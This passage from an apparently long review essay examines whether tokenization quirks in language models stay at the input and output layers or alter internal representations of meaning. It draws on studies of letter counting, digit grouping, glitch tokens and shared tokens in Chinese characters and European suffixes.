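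They then tested whether the model uses the recovered tokens. Each token has a vector w that the model uses to score it as a possible output. At the positions of the token's characters, they removed the part of the hidden state that points along w:

h → h − (h · w)w,

which removes exactly that part if w has length 1. They did this from a chosen layer through to the last one. When the removal began in the early layers, accuracy dropped substantially. When it began later, accuracy hardly changed, although the recovered tokens were often still detectable.

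Yang and colleagues' explanation is that the model has already used the word to interpret the rest of the text by the later layers. This is plausible because attention can carry information about the word to other positions, and the experiment deletes the word only at the positions of its own characters. However, a removal that starts earlier is also a larger intervention, because it covers more layers. Removing an unrelated direction over the same layers would show how much of the damage is specific to the word.

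A second experiment blocked attention between characters of the same word. This also did the most harm when it began in early layers, and blocking only the first five layers lowered the recovery scores. In one example, Yang and colleagues entered "What is the capital of France?" as single characters and blocked attention only within "France". The probability of "Paris" fell from 99.98% to 18%, with "Rome" at 17% and "Berlin" at 12%. The model still treated the question as one about a capital, but it had largely lost the information about which country.

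Within each model, these experiments make a good case that recovered words matter. The comparison between models is much less tidy, as the results for ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, show:

| Model | Highest recovery score | Accuracy, canonical split | Change with single characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 96.8% | 96.8% | −3.5 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 53.8% | 95.6% | −2.3 points |
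| Llama 3.2 3B | 69.9% | 88.6% | −35.8 points |

Qwen recovered the fewest tokens but lost the least accuracy, while Llama recovered more tokens and lost about fifteen times as much accuracy. Timing may explain part of this, because only about a quarter of the tokens were recoverable in Llama's early layers and most of the rest appeared too late to help. But Mistral 7B, whose recovery looked much like Qwen's, lost 58.4 points. Within a family, models with stronger early recovery lost less accuracy. The Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters lost 24.5, 6.7 and 2.3 points, respectively. Yang and colleagues say that none of the architectural features they examined explains the differences between families.

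The recovery score may miss many of Qwen's words, since a comparison with the embedding table can fail for words that the model represents in another form. Qwen's score was 0.86 for tokens of two characters but only 0.39 for those of five or more, and a model that failed to identify most of the longer words would be unlikely to answer so many questions correctly.

A hidden state can be close to the embedding of "France" and still carry other information in the remaining directions, so recovery also doesn't imply that the characters are gone. The removal experiment is designed to leave those directions unchanged, so it can't show whether later layers use the information in them.

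### Later layers can still read the fragments

All the evidence about erasure concerns the last token of a word, but the earlier tokens keep their own positions in every layer. Leaving aside the details of individual heads, the output of attention at position i is

aᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ V hⱼ,

where αᵢⱼ is the weight that position i gives to position j, and V is a matrix that selects what to copy. For "ta" + "ble", the sum has two terms. Even if the state at "ble" were identical to the state for the intact word, a later position could still obtain something different by giving weight to "ta". Yang and colleagues' blocking experiment doesn't rule this out, because it stopped the characters of a word from reading one another but let the rest of the text read them all.

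Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found attention heads that read individual tokens, often in late layers. They studied how models repeat text that appeared earlier, and distinguished token heads, which copy one token at a time, from concept heads, which copy whole words or names. Llama 2 7B receives "windowpane" as "window" + "p" + "ane". When it is about to repeat the word, its token heads attend to "window", the next token it has to output, while its concept heads attend to "ane", where the representation of the whole word has formed.

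Feucht and colleagues used activation patching to find the two kinds of head. They ran the model on a text whose second half repeated the first, then copied one head's output into a run where the first half was different. Copying a token head's output raised the probability of the next token in a random sequence. Copying a concept head's output raised the probability of the second token of a coming word, such as "ax" in "w" + "ax" + "wing", before the model had written the first. This suggests the head was carrying the whole word. Concept heads were concentrated in the early to middle layers, while token heads were more scattered, with more of them in late layers.

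The researchers then disabled each kind of head by replacing its output with an average value. Without its main token heads, Llama 2 could no longer copy meaningless sequences, but it could still translate words and give synonyms. Without its main concept heads, it became worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms but could still copy meaningless sequences. With either kind disabled, it could still copy ordinary English words, because the other kind could copy them too. With 32 token heads disabled, it began to paraphrase sentences it was supposed to repeat, changing "my comments to his lines" to "my comments on his lines". Llama 3 8B and OLMo-2 7B behaved similarly, but disabling token heads in Pythia 6.9B gave less clear results.

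The concept heads appear to carry information that doesn't depend on any particular language. Feucht and colleagues took the output of these heads while Llama 2 was translating a word from Spanish to Italian and inserted it while the model was translating a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model then tended to write the Spanish word's meaning in Chinese.

This is some of the best evidence for a modified version of the argument. Later layers still use the separate tokens, which contradicts the second premise as stated. But they seem to use them mainly for verbatim copying, while other heads do much of the work that depends on meaning. The separation is only partial, since some heads score well on both measures, and token heads may help with meaning when a word is a single token. Feucht and colleagues also didn't test different splits of the same word, so the information in the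 concept heads could still vary with the split.

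## Where known token quirks arise in the model

The third premise of the argument is that token quirks arise at the input or output end of the model. The known quirks have several causes, so the premise needs a separate check for each. Some tokens hide the letters of a word, some group digits in ways that don't suit arithmetic, and some rarely occur in the training text. Other errors appear only when the model writes its answer in tokens.

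A token quirk is peripheral if the failure occurs in the embedding table, the first few layers or the conversion of the model's answer into tokens, but not if the tokens make the middle layers' computation harder and the failure occurs there.

### Letters that the token does not show

Suppose a tokenizer gives "cinnamon" a single token. To count the three n's, the model must have learned the spelling from other text, such as typing errors or instances where the tokenizer split the word differently.

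Cosma, Rușeți and colleagues (2025), in *The Strawberry Problem*, point out that ordinary text rarely states which letters a word contains. They trained small transformers on 19 synthetic tasks. Twelve involved characters, such as deleting a letter or reversing a word, and seven only moved, removed or replaced whole words. The words were meaningless random strings of four, six or eight letters, so the models could rely only on the link between a token and its letters.

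The models learned the word tasks fairly easily. On the character tasks, their accuracy stayed low for much of the training and then rose suddenly. The rise came later when the vocabulary was larger or the tokens were longer, roughly in proportion to

√(V × K),

where V is the number of tokens and K the number of letters in each. Doubling the vocabulary should therefore delay the rise by a factor of √2, or about 1.41. In one model, going from 8,192 to 16,384 tokens moved the rise from step 180,000 to step 260,000, a factor of 1.44. In a larger model it moved from step 81,000 to step 110,000, a factor of 1.36.

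The formula comes from a theory of how models learn which properties belong to which concepts. Cosma and colleagues conclude that learning a token's letters is not fundamentally different from learning a common-sense fact. If they are right, a model miscounts letters because of a gap in its knowledge rather than a fault in how it processes tokens. However, similar learning curves don't show that a model stores both kinds of knowledge in the same layers.

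They also added a small module that let each token attend to its own letters. With the module, the smallest model learned the character tasks by step 77,000. Without it, the model still had not learned them by step 750,000. The module worked best when it supplied the letters in the middle of the network rather than at the beginning or end. This counts slightly against the premise that the problem is confined to the input, since such a problem should be easiest to fix there.

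Spelling and meaning may also be hard to separate during training. In *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, Sato and Sasano (2026) compared models trained under controlled conditions with different training texts and tokenizers. According to the summary by Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) in *Character Information in Language Models*, the models learned about letters partly from the tokenizer's merge rules and regularities of spelling, and partly from meaning and grammar.

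The number of tokens in a word is a poor predictor of letter-counting errors. *CHARBENCH* (Uzan and Pinter, 2026) tested seven models, of which GPT-4o was the best, on strings of 4 to 10 characters, sampled evenly by length. Average accuracy was 77% for counting a given letter, 44% for finding its first position and 32% for finding its last. In the counting task, accuracy correlated only weakly with the number of tokens (−0.05), and more strongly with the letter's true count (−0.31). Models that miscount letters are therefore probably not just failing to assemble the word from its tokens.

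In both position tasks, by contrast, GPT-4o did worse when the token containing the letter was longer, with correlations of about −0.25. This fits the idea that a long token obscures the positions of its letters. But a correlation of that size accounts for only about 6% of the variation in accuracy, so most errors must have other causes.

### Which layers supply the letters

Letter errors could still be peripheral if the middle layers only received the spelling from the early ones. In *SUBTOKENTEST*, Hou, Hu and Zhang (2026) trained linear probes at each of the 28 layers of Qwen2.5 7B. The probes used the hidden state at the last token of a string to predict how often each character occurred in it. They were scored by F1, which runs from 0 to 1, and probes trained on shuffled labels scored about 0.16.

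| Layers | Normal words | Typing errors, random letters and symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | Low | Low |
| First 2–3 | Sharp rise | Sharp rise |
| Up to about 20 | Flat or falling slightly | Flat or falling slightly |
| After about 20 | Stable | Second rise |

The low score at the embedding is expected because the last token has not yet received any information from the earlier ones. After two or three layers, the state at the last token holds a good deal of information about the letters of the whole word. So for normal words, the model doesn't seem to need the middle layers to obtain this information. But the probe measured the state at the word itself, and the model has to produce its answer at a later position.

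Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, asked four models of about 7 billion parameters to spell out single tokens and looked at the positions where the models write the letters. Llama 3 8B spelled correctly 94% of the time. In three of the models, a nonlinear probe could read the first letter from the token's embedding with more than 80% accuracy, but it did worse on each later letter. During spelling, the next letter became much easier to read at a particular layer, about 45% of the way through the network in Llama 3 8B.

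Hiraoka and Inui take this to mean that the middle and upper layers reconstruct the spelling. But when the model is about to write the "k" in "token", the probe reads the state at the "o" the model has just written. The sudden improvement could instead come from attention bringing the spelling over from the word's own position.

Acharya and colleagues compared the two positions in 16 open models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They probed the word's tokens in a sentence with no question, such as one stating that the word "cat" appears in it, and the final position of a prompt with a question, such as what the last letter of "cat" is. To avoid crediting the probes with easy guesses, they subtracted the accuracy of simple predictors given only information such as the word's length or which letters it contained.

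In all 16 models, the word's tokens carried information about its first, last and most frequent letters. For the last letter, 73% of this information was already in the embedding. The information in the word's tokens did not grow reliably with model size. Asking the question added information at the answer position, and larger models added more of it in the second half of the network. The answer position held less information about the last letter than the word did in Qwen3 0.6B (0.257 against 0.307 above the simple predictors), but more in Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters (0.434 against 0.344).

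Models seem to store much of a word's spelling near the input but retrieve it, or work out the answer from it, much later. Acharya and colleagues caution that their probes don't show which the late layers do, or whether the model uses the information at all. A word held out for testing could also end in a token that occurred in training, which may have made the early layers seem to hold more spelling information than they do.

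Datta and colleagues found that small models encode letter counts they don't report, and they place the failure even later in the model. They converted hidden states into predictions at each layer and found that the last two layers made the correct count less likely relative to a default answer. Qwen2.5 3B, for example, nearly always answered "1", and its final layer raised the probability of that answer by about 30%. If counting fails there, the fault is at the output end, as the premise requires.

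This evidence has two problems. Datta and colleagues measured the effect only on questions that the model got wrong, where the wrong answer has to be ahead by the end, so part of the effect is built in. Their probes may also have relied on word length, because long words are more likely to contain a letter three times. In the first version of Acharya and colleagues' counting task, length alone predicted the answer 44% of the time, compared with 31% for always choosing the most common count. After Acharya and colleagues removed such shortcuts, their probes still beat the simple predictors in 14 of 16 models when the prompt included three worked examples. So models do seem to encode letter counts, but less clearly than Datta and colleagues' figure of 80% suggests.

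The difficulty of counting letters begins at the input, because a token does not show its letters, but it also involves the middle and late layers, where the model has to use learned spelling to produce the answer. Trouble counting the letters in "cinnamon" is weak evidence about the model's concept of cinnamon, because a model can represent what cinnamon is without being able to retrieve its spelling.

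### Digits grouped from the left

Singh and Strouse's experiment with commas showed how much the grouping of digits matters. They also looked for a pattern in GPT-3.5's mistakes on 1,300 sums of numbers with seven to nine digits. When the answer was as long as one of the numbers, grouping digits from the left did little harm. When the answer was longer than both, accuracy fell to 8.25%. Nearly all the wrong answers had the first three digits right and the fourth wrong. The number of carries made no clear difference.

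The sum 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536 suggests why the fourth digit is so difficult. The first groups give 830 + 352 = 1182, or 1183 with the carry from the right. The first output token holds only "118", so the "3" must begin the next token. The second groups give 208 + 945 = 1153, which leaves 153 after the carry. At the fourth digit, the model therefore has to write "315", the first output token that joins the last digit of one group's result to the first two digits of the next.

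Models have much less trouble when every number fits into one token. *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (2026) reports about 99% accuracy for Llama 3 8B on sums of numbers up to 999 with answers from 200 to 999. These sums are also shorter, which may explain some of the accuracy. Still, the result shows that the model can add, which makes it more plausible that many errors in longer sums come from misaligning the groups of digits.

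According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), Qwen and early Llama models give each digit its own token, while newer Llama models and OpenAI's recent open models use tokens of up to three digits. The paper cites controlled experiments that found better arithmetic with single-digit tokens.

Splitting numbers into single digits does not prevent misalignment, though. In tests of leading models from 2025, Bie and colleagues found that GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 most often shifted one number by three places, while the Gemini and Gemma models usually shifted it by one. They attribute the difference to how the tokenizers divide digits. Models apparently tend to be off by one token, whatever its size, so the tokenizer determines how far the numbers shift. But the error comes from tracking positions incorrectly in a long sequence, which better digit grouping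 would not necessarily fix.

Unfamiliar digit tokens can also disrupt reasoning after the arithmetic is finished. *A CPU Inside an LLM* (2026) describes building an exact arithmetic circuit into the weights of a Granite model. The circuit wrote its results one digit at a time, although Granite had learned to read numbers in tokens of up to three digits. Adding the circuit made the model's final answer wrong on 19 of 60 problems. In 18 of those, the circuit had calculated every value correctly.

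The study attributes nine of the failures to attention heads that copied the wrong tokens because they acted as if a number took up fewer positions. In four others, the model's output began to express doubt about correct results. The unmodified model also made mistakes when the researchers forced it to write 1245 as four tokens. This is a small test of one model, using a way of splitting numbers that it had not learned, but it shows a digit quirk affecting how the model uses a number later in its reasoning.

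It is unclear whether the quirk is peripheral in single sums. Changing only the tokens removes many of the errors, but none of these studies traces the alignment failure in a long sum to particular layers. The Granite result is evidence that the quirk is not peripheral when a model has to reuse a number in later steps.

### Tokens hardly seen in training

Developers often train the tokenizer and the model on different texts, so a string common in the tokenizer's training text can get its own token but rarely appear in the model's. The best-known example of such a glitch token is " SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username that has its own token in GPT-2 and GPT-3. When users asked one version of GPT-3 to repeat the name, it wrote "distribute".

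Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, developed an automatic search for glitch tokens and found them in a wide range of models. They used each model's weights to pick out suspicious tokens, then tested whether the model could repeat them.

The weights reveal these tokens because training adjusts a token's embedding only when the token occurs in the input. Many training procedures also shrink every weight slightly at each step. If e₀ is the starting embedding of a token that never occurs, η the learning rate and λ the strength of the shrinking, then after n steps the embedding is

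e = (1 − ηλ)ⁿ e₀.

An unusually short embedding is therefore a warning sign, at least in models that keep separate tables for input and output.

The output table has a different problem. At every step, training raises the score of the token that actually came next and lowers the scores of all others. Let w be the output vector of a token that never comes next, h the hidden state and p the probability the model gives to the token. A simple training step changes w to

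w − ηph,

which makes the token less likely after similar text. The model thus learns never to write the token, and would struggle to repeat it even if it recognised it.

The faulty vectors behind glitch tokens are in the model's input and output embedding tables. The middle layers may respond erratically to a meaningless input vector, but the model could still represent the same name correctly when familiar tokens spell it. However, glitch tokens are rare in ordinary text, so they provide only weak support for the general claim that token quirks leave a model's concepts unaffected.

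### Errors in writing tokens out

Some errors occur because a prompt ends partway through a token, as with "natural language processin", which is missing its final "g". *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (2024) calls this the prompt boundary problem. It arises because users think of text as characters, while the model assigns probabilities to sequences of tokens.

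The probabilities can be converted. If p(δ) is the model's probability for a complete token sequence δ, the probability that a text begins with the characters s is

P(s) = Σ p(δ), summed over every δ whose text begins with s.

For "natural language processin", the sum includes token sequences in which "processing" is a single token. These have nearly all the probability, so the next letter is almost certainly "g". Xu and colleagues' method for completing such prompts works on the same principle. It succeeds without changing the model's weights, which is good evidence that the prompt boundary problem is peripheral.

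The word-replacement errors in *Say Anything but This* are harder to place. The experiment used news articles in which brackets marked 5% of the words for replacement, leaving out very common words such as "the". When a model wrote the old word in new tokens, the study calls the result a phantom edit. It traces only these failures to the tokenizer, not those in which the model repeated the same tokens, and it sorts them into eight classes:

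| Change in the tokens | Example |
|---|---|
| Leading space added or dropped | " February" and "February" |
| Space split off or joined to the word | " Guy" → " " + "Guy" |
| Space replaced by a new line | " However" → new line + "However" |
| Word broken into pieces | "unbelievable" → "un" + "bel" + "ievable" |
| Name divided differently | "Dorm" + "er" → "D" + "orm" + "er" |
| Prefix or other word part separated | "repaid" → "re" + "paid" |
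| Acronym broken up | "HIV" → "H" + "IV" |
| Final "s" separated | "rights" → "right" + "s" |

In Gemma 3 4B, 72% of phantom edits exchanged a single token for another, mostly because of a leading space. The study concludes that the model mistook the new token for a new word. But the brackets may explain many of these cases. The word in "[February]" comes directly after a bracket, so it has no leading space. If the model leaves out the brackets, the word follows a space and normally gets the other token. The token would then change even if the model had simply copied the word. This explanation works less well for the roughly 20% of phantom edits in which the model used more tokens than before.

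The researchers then blocked the tokens that had appeared in phantom edits. Phantom edits fell to between 0% and about 5%, and most models also left fewer words unchanged. The researchers take this as a sign that the models could have replaced the words all along. But blocking these tokens also makes the old word harder to write, which pushes the model towards a different word whether or not it had misunderstood the task.

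We don't know where in the model phantom edits arise, because the study examined only what the models wrote. Jain and colleagues found that differences between splits grow in the final layer during training, which would fit a cause near the output, but they did not test word replacement.

### Improvement without a new tokenizer

Many token quirks have become less common in leading models that still read tokens. Hou and colleagues tested this with ten practical tasks, including reading board positions, hiding digits in phone numbers and drawing aligned tables. The table gives some of the results for GPT-4 and GPT-5, with the number of tokens each model wrote:

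| Task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Tokens, GPT-4 | Tokens, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding text from keystrokes | 0% | 100% | 22 | 1,011 |
| Hiding sensitive numbers | 59% | 98% | 239 | 2,579 |
| Finding diagonal lines in the board game Gomoku | 34% | 94% | 472 | 11,618 |
| Writing and reading ciphers | 25% | 40% | 554 | 10,103 |
| Aligning tables | 21% | 36% | 418 | 9,981 |

(The token counts for keystrokes and Gomoku also cover a second version of each task.)

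Much of the improvement comes from written reasoning. DeepSeek-R1, for example, copied out the Gomoku board character by character. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 97% on diagonal lines, but only 42% when it used less reasoning. When a model writes characters separately, each becomes its own input token, so the model can process the text again from the first layer with a more suitable split. Similarly, Singh and Strouse found in 2024 that GPT-3.5 recovered nearly all its lost accuracy when it first repeated the numbers with commas.

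This works around the quirk. For digits, it supports the view that the model could already add and that the grouping interfered. For letters, the support is weaker, because the model must already encode a word's spelling to write it out. Using a program avoids the problem more completely. In Bie and colleagues' tests, every model lost accuracy as numbers grew longer except Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution, which still made some errors when it didn't run the code or when it miscopied the result.

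Models can also improve without writing anything out. In Cosma and colleagues' experiments, a model with 150 million parameters learned the character tasks by step 81,000 without access to letters, almost as early as the 10-million-parameter model that had the letter module. If larger models mainly improved at the edge, the letter information at the word itself should grow with size. Acharya and colleagues instead found the growth in the second half of the network, which suggests that such gains might arise there. This counts against the premise for tasks such as naming a word's last letter, but the corrected counting tasks showed no significant trend with size.

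Some apparent progress may be memorisation. Rabe and colleagues present examples from January 2026 as evidence that developers had trained recent models on the "strawberry" question. Two months earlier, a misspelling with an extra "r" and a distracting parenthesis had misled a Gemini model. These are a few hand-picked examples, but if a model had memorised the answer, its success would not show where the quirk arises.

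The models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores probably understate what the best models of late 2026 can do. Even a perfect score on letter counting or long addition would not settle the third premise, because a model could get one through written reasoning, code or memory. A more informative test would use current models, without tools or written reasoning, on questions about the letters of invented words and the sums of long numbers, and compare their answers when the same question is split into tokens in several ways.

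## Whether tokenization changes what words mean to a model

Researchers can test the argument's conclusion without first settling where each token quirk arises. If tokens leave a model's concepts unaffected, the model shouldn't represent two words with unrelated meanings as more similar just because they share a token. But words that share a token also share letters, and often a meaningful part such as a suffix. A fair test has to separate the effect of the shared token from the effect of the shared meaningful part.

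### Chinese characters that share a first token

Haslett found a way to do this in Chinese. Chinese characters contain semantic radicals, components that often hint at the meaning. The characters for "tea" (茶) and "stem" (茎), for example, both contain the "grass" radical (艹). A language model receives each character as three bytes in UTF-8, a standard way of storing text, rather than as a set of radicals. The tokenizer either keeps the three bytes together as one token or splits them.

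The bytes still contain information about a character's radical, because the people who assigned the codes in the early 1990s arranged the characters by radical. Two random characters share a radical about 2% of the time, but two that begin with the same two bytes share one about 84% of the time. Tokenizers often merge these two bytes into a single token. Characters with the same first token share a radical about 70% of the time with GPT-4's tokenizer, 94% with GPT-4o's and 92% with Llama 3's.

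The exceptions make the experiment possible. Each pair of opening bytes covers a block of fixed size, while some radicals occur in many more characters than others, so a block can contain the end of one radical's list and the start of the next. Haslett could therefore vary the token and the radical separately, in a two-by-two design. One item for GPT-4o pairs 骆 ("camel"), which contains the "horse" radical, with four other characters:

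| Second character | Same first token as "camel" | Same radical as "camel" |
|---|---|---|
| 骐 (spotted horse) | Yes | Yes |
| 骶 (tailbone) | Yes | No |
| 驸 (extra horse) | No | Yes |
| 隼 (falcon) | No | No |

Haslett chose the last three to be as close as possible to the first in frequency, then fitted an equation to the models' answers:

answer = b₀ + b₁ × token + b₂ × radical + b₃ × similarity.

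The token and radical terms are 0.5 when the pair shares that feature and −0.5 when it doesn't, so b₁ and b₂ give the average change in the answer from sharing it. The last term is the cosine similarity of the two characters in FastText, an older method that gives each word a fixed vector based on the contexts it occurs in. This term controls for the possibility that characters with the same first token are also closer in meaning.

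The first experiment asked whether two characters contain the same radical. The second asked how similar they are in meaning, on a scale from 1 to 5, and did not mention radicals. In the third, the model saw five characters and had to say which was unlike the other four. Four of them shared both a radical and a first token, and Haslett varied the fifth. These are the effects for GPT-4o and for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1:

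| Measure | Model | Shared first token | Shared radical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "yes, same radical" | GPT-4o | +0.542 | +0.365 |
| | Llama 3 | +0.434 | +0.187 |
| Similarity rating (1 to 5) | GPT-4o | +0.264 | +0.546 |
| | Llama 3 | +0.744 | +0.723 |
| Probability of picking the fifth character | GPT-4o | −0.455 | −0.218 |
| | Llama 3 | −0.425 | −0.239 |

In the first experiment, two of the three models said "yes" more often to pairs like "camel" and "tailbone", which share only the token, than to pairs like "camel" and "extra horse", which share only the radical. For GPT-4, the radical had a larger effect than the token (0.568 against 0.224). Haslett attributes this to the test items, because GPT-4 splits more characters than the other two models do, including many common ones.

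Questions about radicals concern written form, so wrong answers could be ordinary token quirks, like miscounting the letters in "strawberry". The similarity ratings are better evidence because the models were asked only about meaning. Sharing a token raised GPT-4o's rating about as much as a 0.11 increase in FastText similarity would, and Llama 3's about as much as a 0.29 increase. However, the prompt called the items Chinese characters and presented them without context, which may have drawn some attention to their form. The odd-one-out task is weaker evidence because the instructions don't specify how the characters should be alike, so a model that groups them by form hasn't misunderstood anything.

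If misleading tokens cause the problem, giving more characters their own token, as newer tokenizers tend to do, might help. Haslett tested this by comparing one-token characters with characters split into three tokens, one for each byte, and found that the models did worse on the one-token characters. When two characters shared a radical, GPT-4 gave "yes" a probability of 0.986 if they were three tokens each but only 0.219 if they were one, and the figures for GPT-4o were 0.999 and 0.432. In another odd-one-out task, GPT-4 picked the character with a different radical with a probability of 0.987 for three-token characters and 0.409 for one-token characters.

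The one-token characters were much more common, so familiarity should have helped the models with them. These characters are also a problem for the claim that early layers remove the influence of tokens, because they need no assembly. The models evidently know less about their parts because the tokenizer never splits them. However, characters with the same radical nearly always start with the same byte, so in the three-token condition Haslett could not separate the effect of the radical from that of the shared token. GPT-4o's three-token results also come from only 17 pairs per condition.

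### Suffixes in twelve European languages

The results might have been peculiar to the arrangement of Chinese characters in UTF-8, which is a historical accident, so Haslett ran a sixth experiment on suffixes in 12 European languages. In one French item, GPT-4 had to find the odd one out among "portons", "sortons", "perdons", "nichons" and "entrons". All five are verbs with the first person plural ending "-ons". The last token is "ons" in the first four words but "rons" in "entrons". In a similar English item, "whimpering" ends in the token "pering", while the other words end in the token "ing".

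The five words in each group had the same length, number of tokens and part of speech, and were similar in frequency. The only relevant difference between the fifth word and the others was its last token, so a model unaffected by tokenization should have picked it about 20% of the time. GPT-4 and GPT-4o picked it 34% of the time, and Llama 3 26%. When all five words had the same last token, all three models picked the fifth word close to 20% of the time.

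The effect was significant in English for all three models, but for Llama 3 it was not significant in five of the other languages, including French and German. It was also small compared with the effect of a real difference in suffix. When the fifth word had a different suffix, GPT-4 and GPT-4o picked it more than 90% of the time. Tokenization seems to have affected the choice mainly when the question had no right answer.

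### Related and unrelated words in 17 languages

These experiments tested semantic radicals and suffixes, which are parts of words, so they leave some doubt about whether tokens affect the meanings of whole words. *Large Language Model Tokens are Psychologically Salient*, by Haslett, Chan and Hsiao, examined whole words in 17 languages. It used an existing collection of word pairs from priming experiments, which measure how much faster people recognise a word after reading a related one. French readers, for example, recognised "morphine" in 628 milliseconds after "aspirine" and in 690 after "conclusion".

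About 12% of the related pairs share a token in GPT-4o's tokenizer and 14% in Llama 3's. "Aspirine" and "morphine" both end in "ine". The researchers left out English because almost none of its pairs shared a token. They measured how similar each pair was to a model in three ways: by asking GPT-4o to rate how related the words were, by giving GPT-4o an odd-one-out task, and by comparing hidden states in Llama 3.1 8B. They then checked how well each measure agreed with FastText:

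| Measure of similarity | Correlation with FastText, shared token | Correlation with FastText, no shared token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's ratings | 0.054 | 0.220 |
| GPT-4o's odd-one-out choices | 0.264 | 0.381 |
| Llama 3's hidden states | 0.135 | 0.259 |

A weaker correlation could have several causes, but the way the models differed from FastText supports the researchers' explanation. Words that shared a token tended to be similar in the models even when they were dissimilar in FastText.

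The hidden states came from layer 12 of 32, later than the layers where Kaplan and colleagues could best get a similar model to repeat a multi-token word. But the result may not show that a token's influence lasts after the model has assembled the word, because Haslett and colleagues averaged the similarity of every token in one word to every token in the other. For "aspir" + "ine" and "morph" + "ine", one of the four comparisons is between "ine" and "ine". Those two states begin as the same vector, and they could stay similar even if the rest of the model used only the meaning of the whole word. A cleaner test would compare only the last tokens of words that share an earlier one, such as "intradisciplinary" and "intrusiveness", which both begin with "intr".

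### Tokens as units of human reading

Haslett and colleagues also offer a more favourable view, in which a model that responds to shared tokens may in some ways resemble a human reader, since people are influenced by parts of words too. To test this, they checked whether tokens predict human behaviour better than other strings of letters do.

Their first evidence comes from the priming experiments. People recognised a word faster when it ended with the same token as the word before it, even after the researchers controlled for how many letters the endings shared. This was true for all four tokenizers they tried. Short shared beginnings are known to speed up recognition, while longer ones can slow it down. In their data, this pattern depended on whether the shared beginning was a token.

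The second piece of evidence comes from word association in English, where people see a word and say what comes to mind. If a word has few close neighbours in meaning, people sometimes respond with one that sounds similar, such as "urinal" for "diurnal". Overlap in tokens predicted this tendency, but overlap in other strings of letters did not. Associations from three language models showed the same pattern.

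The priming result may partly reflect real suffixes, since many tokens are also suffixes and the analysis controlled only for the length of the overlap. The association result avoids this problem because it is based only on words that don't divide into smaller meaningful parts.

The resemblance to human reading makes the token effect less strange, but it doesn't show that tokens leave concepts unaffected, because recognising a word quickly is different from judging what it means. A person may read "dig" faster after "dog" without thinking the two are related. Haslett and colleagues accept this distinction and conclude that the models rely too much on tokens, even though the tokens are useful.

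*How Much Semantic Information is Available in Large Language Model Tokens?*, by Haslett and Cai, helps explain why a model would use tokens in this way. They compared three kinds of word pair (pairs that share a token, pairs that share another string of the same length, and random pairs) in 41 languages and for the tokenizers of GPT-2, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. In Tagalog, the average FastText similarity was 0.201 for pairs that shared a GPT-4 token, 0.178 for pairs that shared another string and 0.135 for random pairs. Averaged over the tokenizers and all the languages except English, pairs that shared a token were about 12% more similar than pairs that shared another string, and about 52% more similar than random pairs.

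Only some of this similarity comes from suffixes and other meaningful parts. Words that shared a token were still more similar than words that didn't, even when a program that divides words into meaningful parts found none in common. The remaining similarity may come from historical links, like the one between "purse" and "bursary", or from parts that the program missed. Tokens were less informative in languages that don't use the Latin alphabet, although GPT-4o's tokenizer improved on GPT-4's.

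A shared token is therefore weak evidence that two words are related. Using this evidence helps a model predict text, especially when it has rarely seen a word, but causes errors when unrelated words share a token. On this view, the inflated ratings are a side effect of learning something useful. This makes it less plausible that the early layers simply discard the tokens, because doing so would lose information about rare words.

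Invented words can test how human-like this use of word parts is, because neither people nor models can have memorised the words' meanings. In *Pseudowords as probes*, Chen, Loca and colleagues (2026) gave five models two tasks that Italian readers had already done. In one, the reader saw a real word, such as "alcolismo" ("alcoholism"), and chose which of two invented words, such as "enfi" and "mavinchi", was closer in meaning. In the other, the reader matched an invented word to one of two real words.

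In the first task, the models agreed with individual readers between 48.5% and 58.8% of the time, and only one result was significantly better than chance. FastText, which builds its vectors from overlapping strings of letters, agreed with readers 66.3% of the time. In the second task, four of the five models did better than chance with at least one version of the prompt. The best result was 59.7%, slightly above FastText's 58.1%.

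Readers also disagreed with one another, typically splitting about 71 to 29. Even a model that always chose the most popular answer would therefore have agreed with individual readers only about 71% of the time. The comparison with FastText is also lopsided, because the original experimenters used FastText to choose the words. Still, the models fell well short of what was possible in the first task.

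Chen and colleagues suggest tokenization as one explanation. GPT-4o's tokenizer splits the invented word "mesetta" into "mes" and "etta", which isolates a real Italian suffix, but it splits "silargloipe" into "sil", "arg", "lo" and "ipe", none of which is a useful clue. But they did not vary the tokens, and they consider a lack of suitable training data equally possible. Their results count against the idea that models generally use parts of words as people do, but don't refute the narrower finding that tokens predict which real words prime each other.

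### Numbers as quantities and as strings

Written form can also affect concepts that seem far from spelling. Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, asked six models to rate the similarity of every pair of whole numbers from 0 to 999. They compared the ratings with two measures of distance. One was numerical and, apart from a tiny adjustment for zero, equals

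1 − (smaller number / larger number).

The other measure was edit distance, the fewest digits one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one number into the other. The numbers 100 and 200 are 0.5 apart by the numerical measure, a large distance on a scale from 0 to 1, but only one step apart by edit distance.

Numerical distance alone explained about 61% of the variation in the ratings on average, edit distance alone about 21%, and the two together about 73%. When the prompt labelled the numbers as integers, the share explained by edit distance alone fell to about 16%. The models' ratings of how close two numbers are seem to depend on both their values and how they are written, and the integer label reduces the effect of how they are written without removing it.

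This can lead to bad decisions. In one test, the models had to choose the test tube whose chemical concentration was closer to 785 parts per million. One tube had 685 and the other had 791. The second is closer, but the first differs from 785 by only one digit. Llama 3.1 8B chose wrongly on 36.86% of such questions, the 70-billion-parameter version on 11.38%, and GPT-4o on 0.02%. With five-digit numbers, the error rates rose to 47.03%, 19.04% and 0.41%.

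Marjieh and colleagues chose the range from 0 to 999 because every number in it is a single token in the models they studied, so these results are not evidence that splitting a number distorts it. The digits are hidden inside the token, as letters are. The five-digit numbers may be harder because they take several tokens or just because they are longer.

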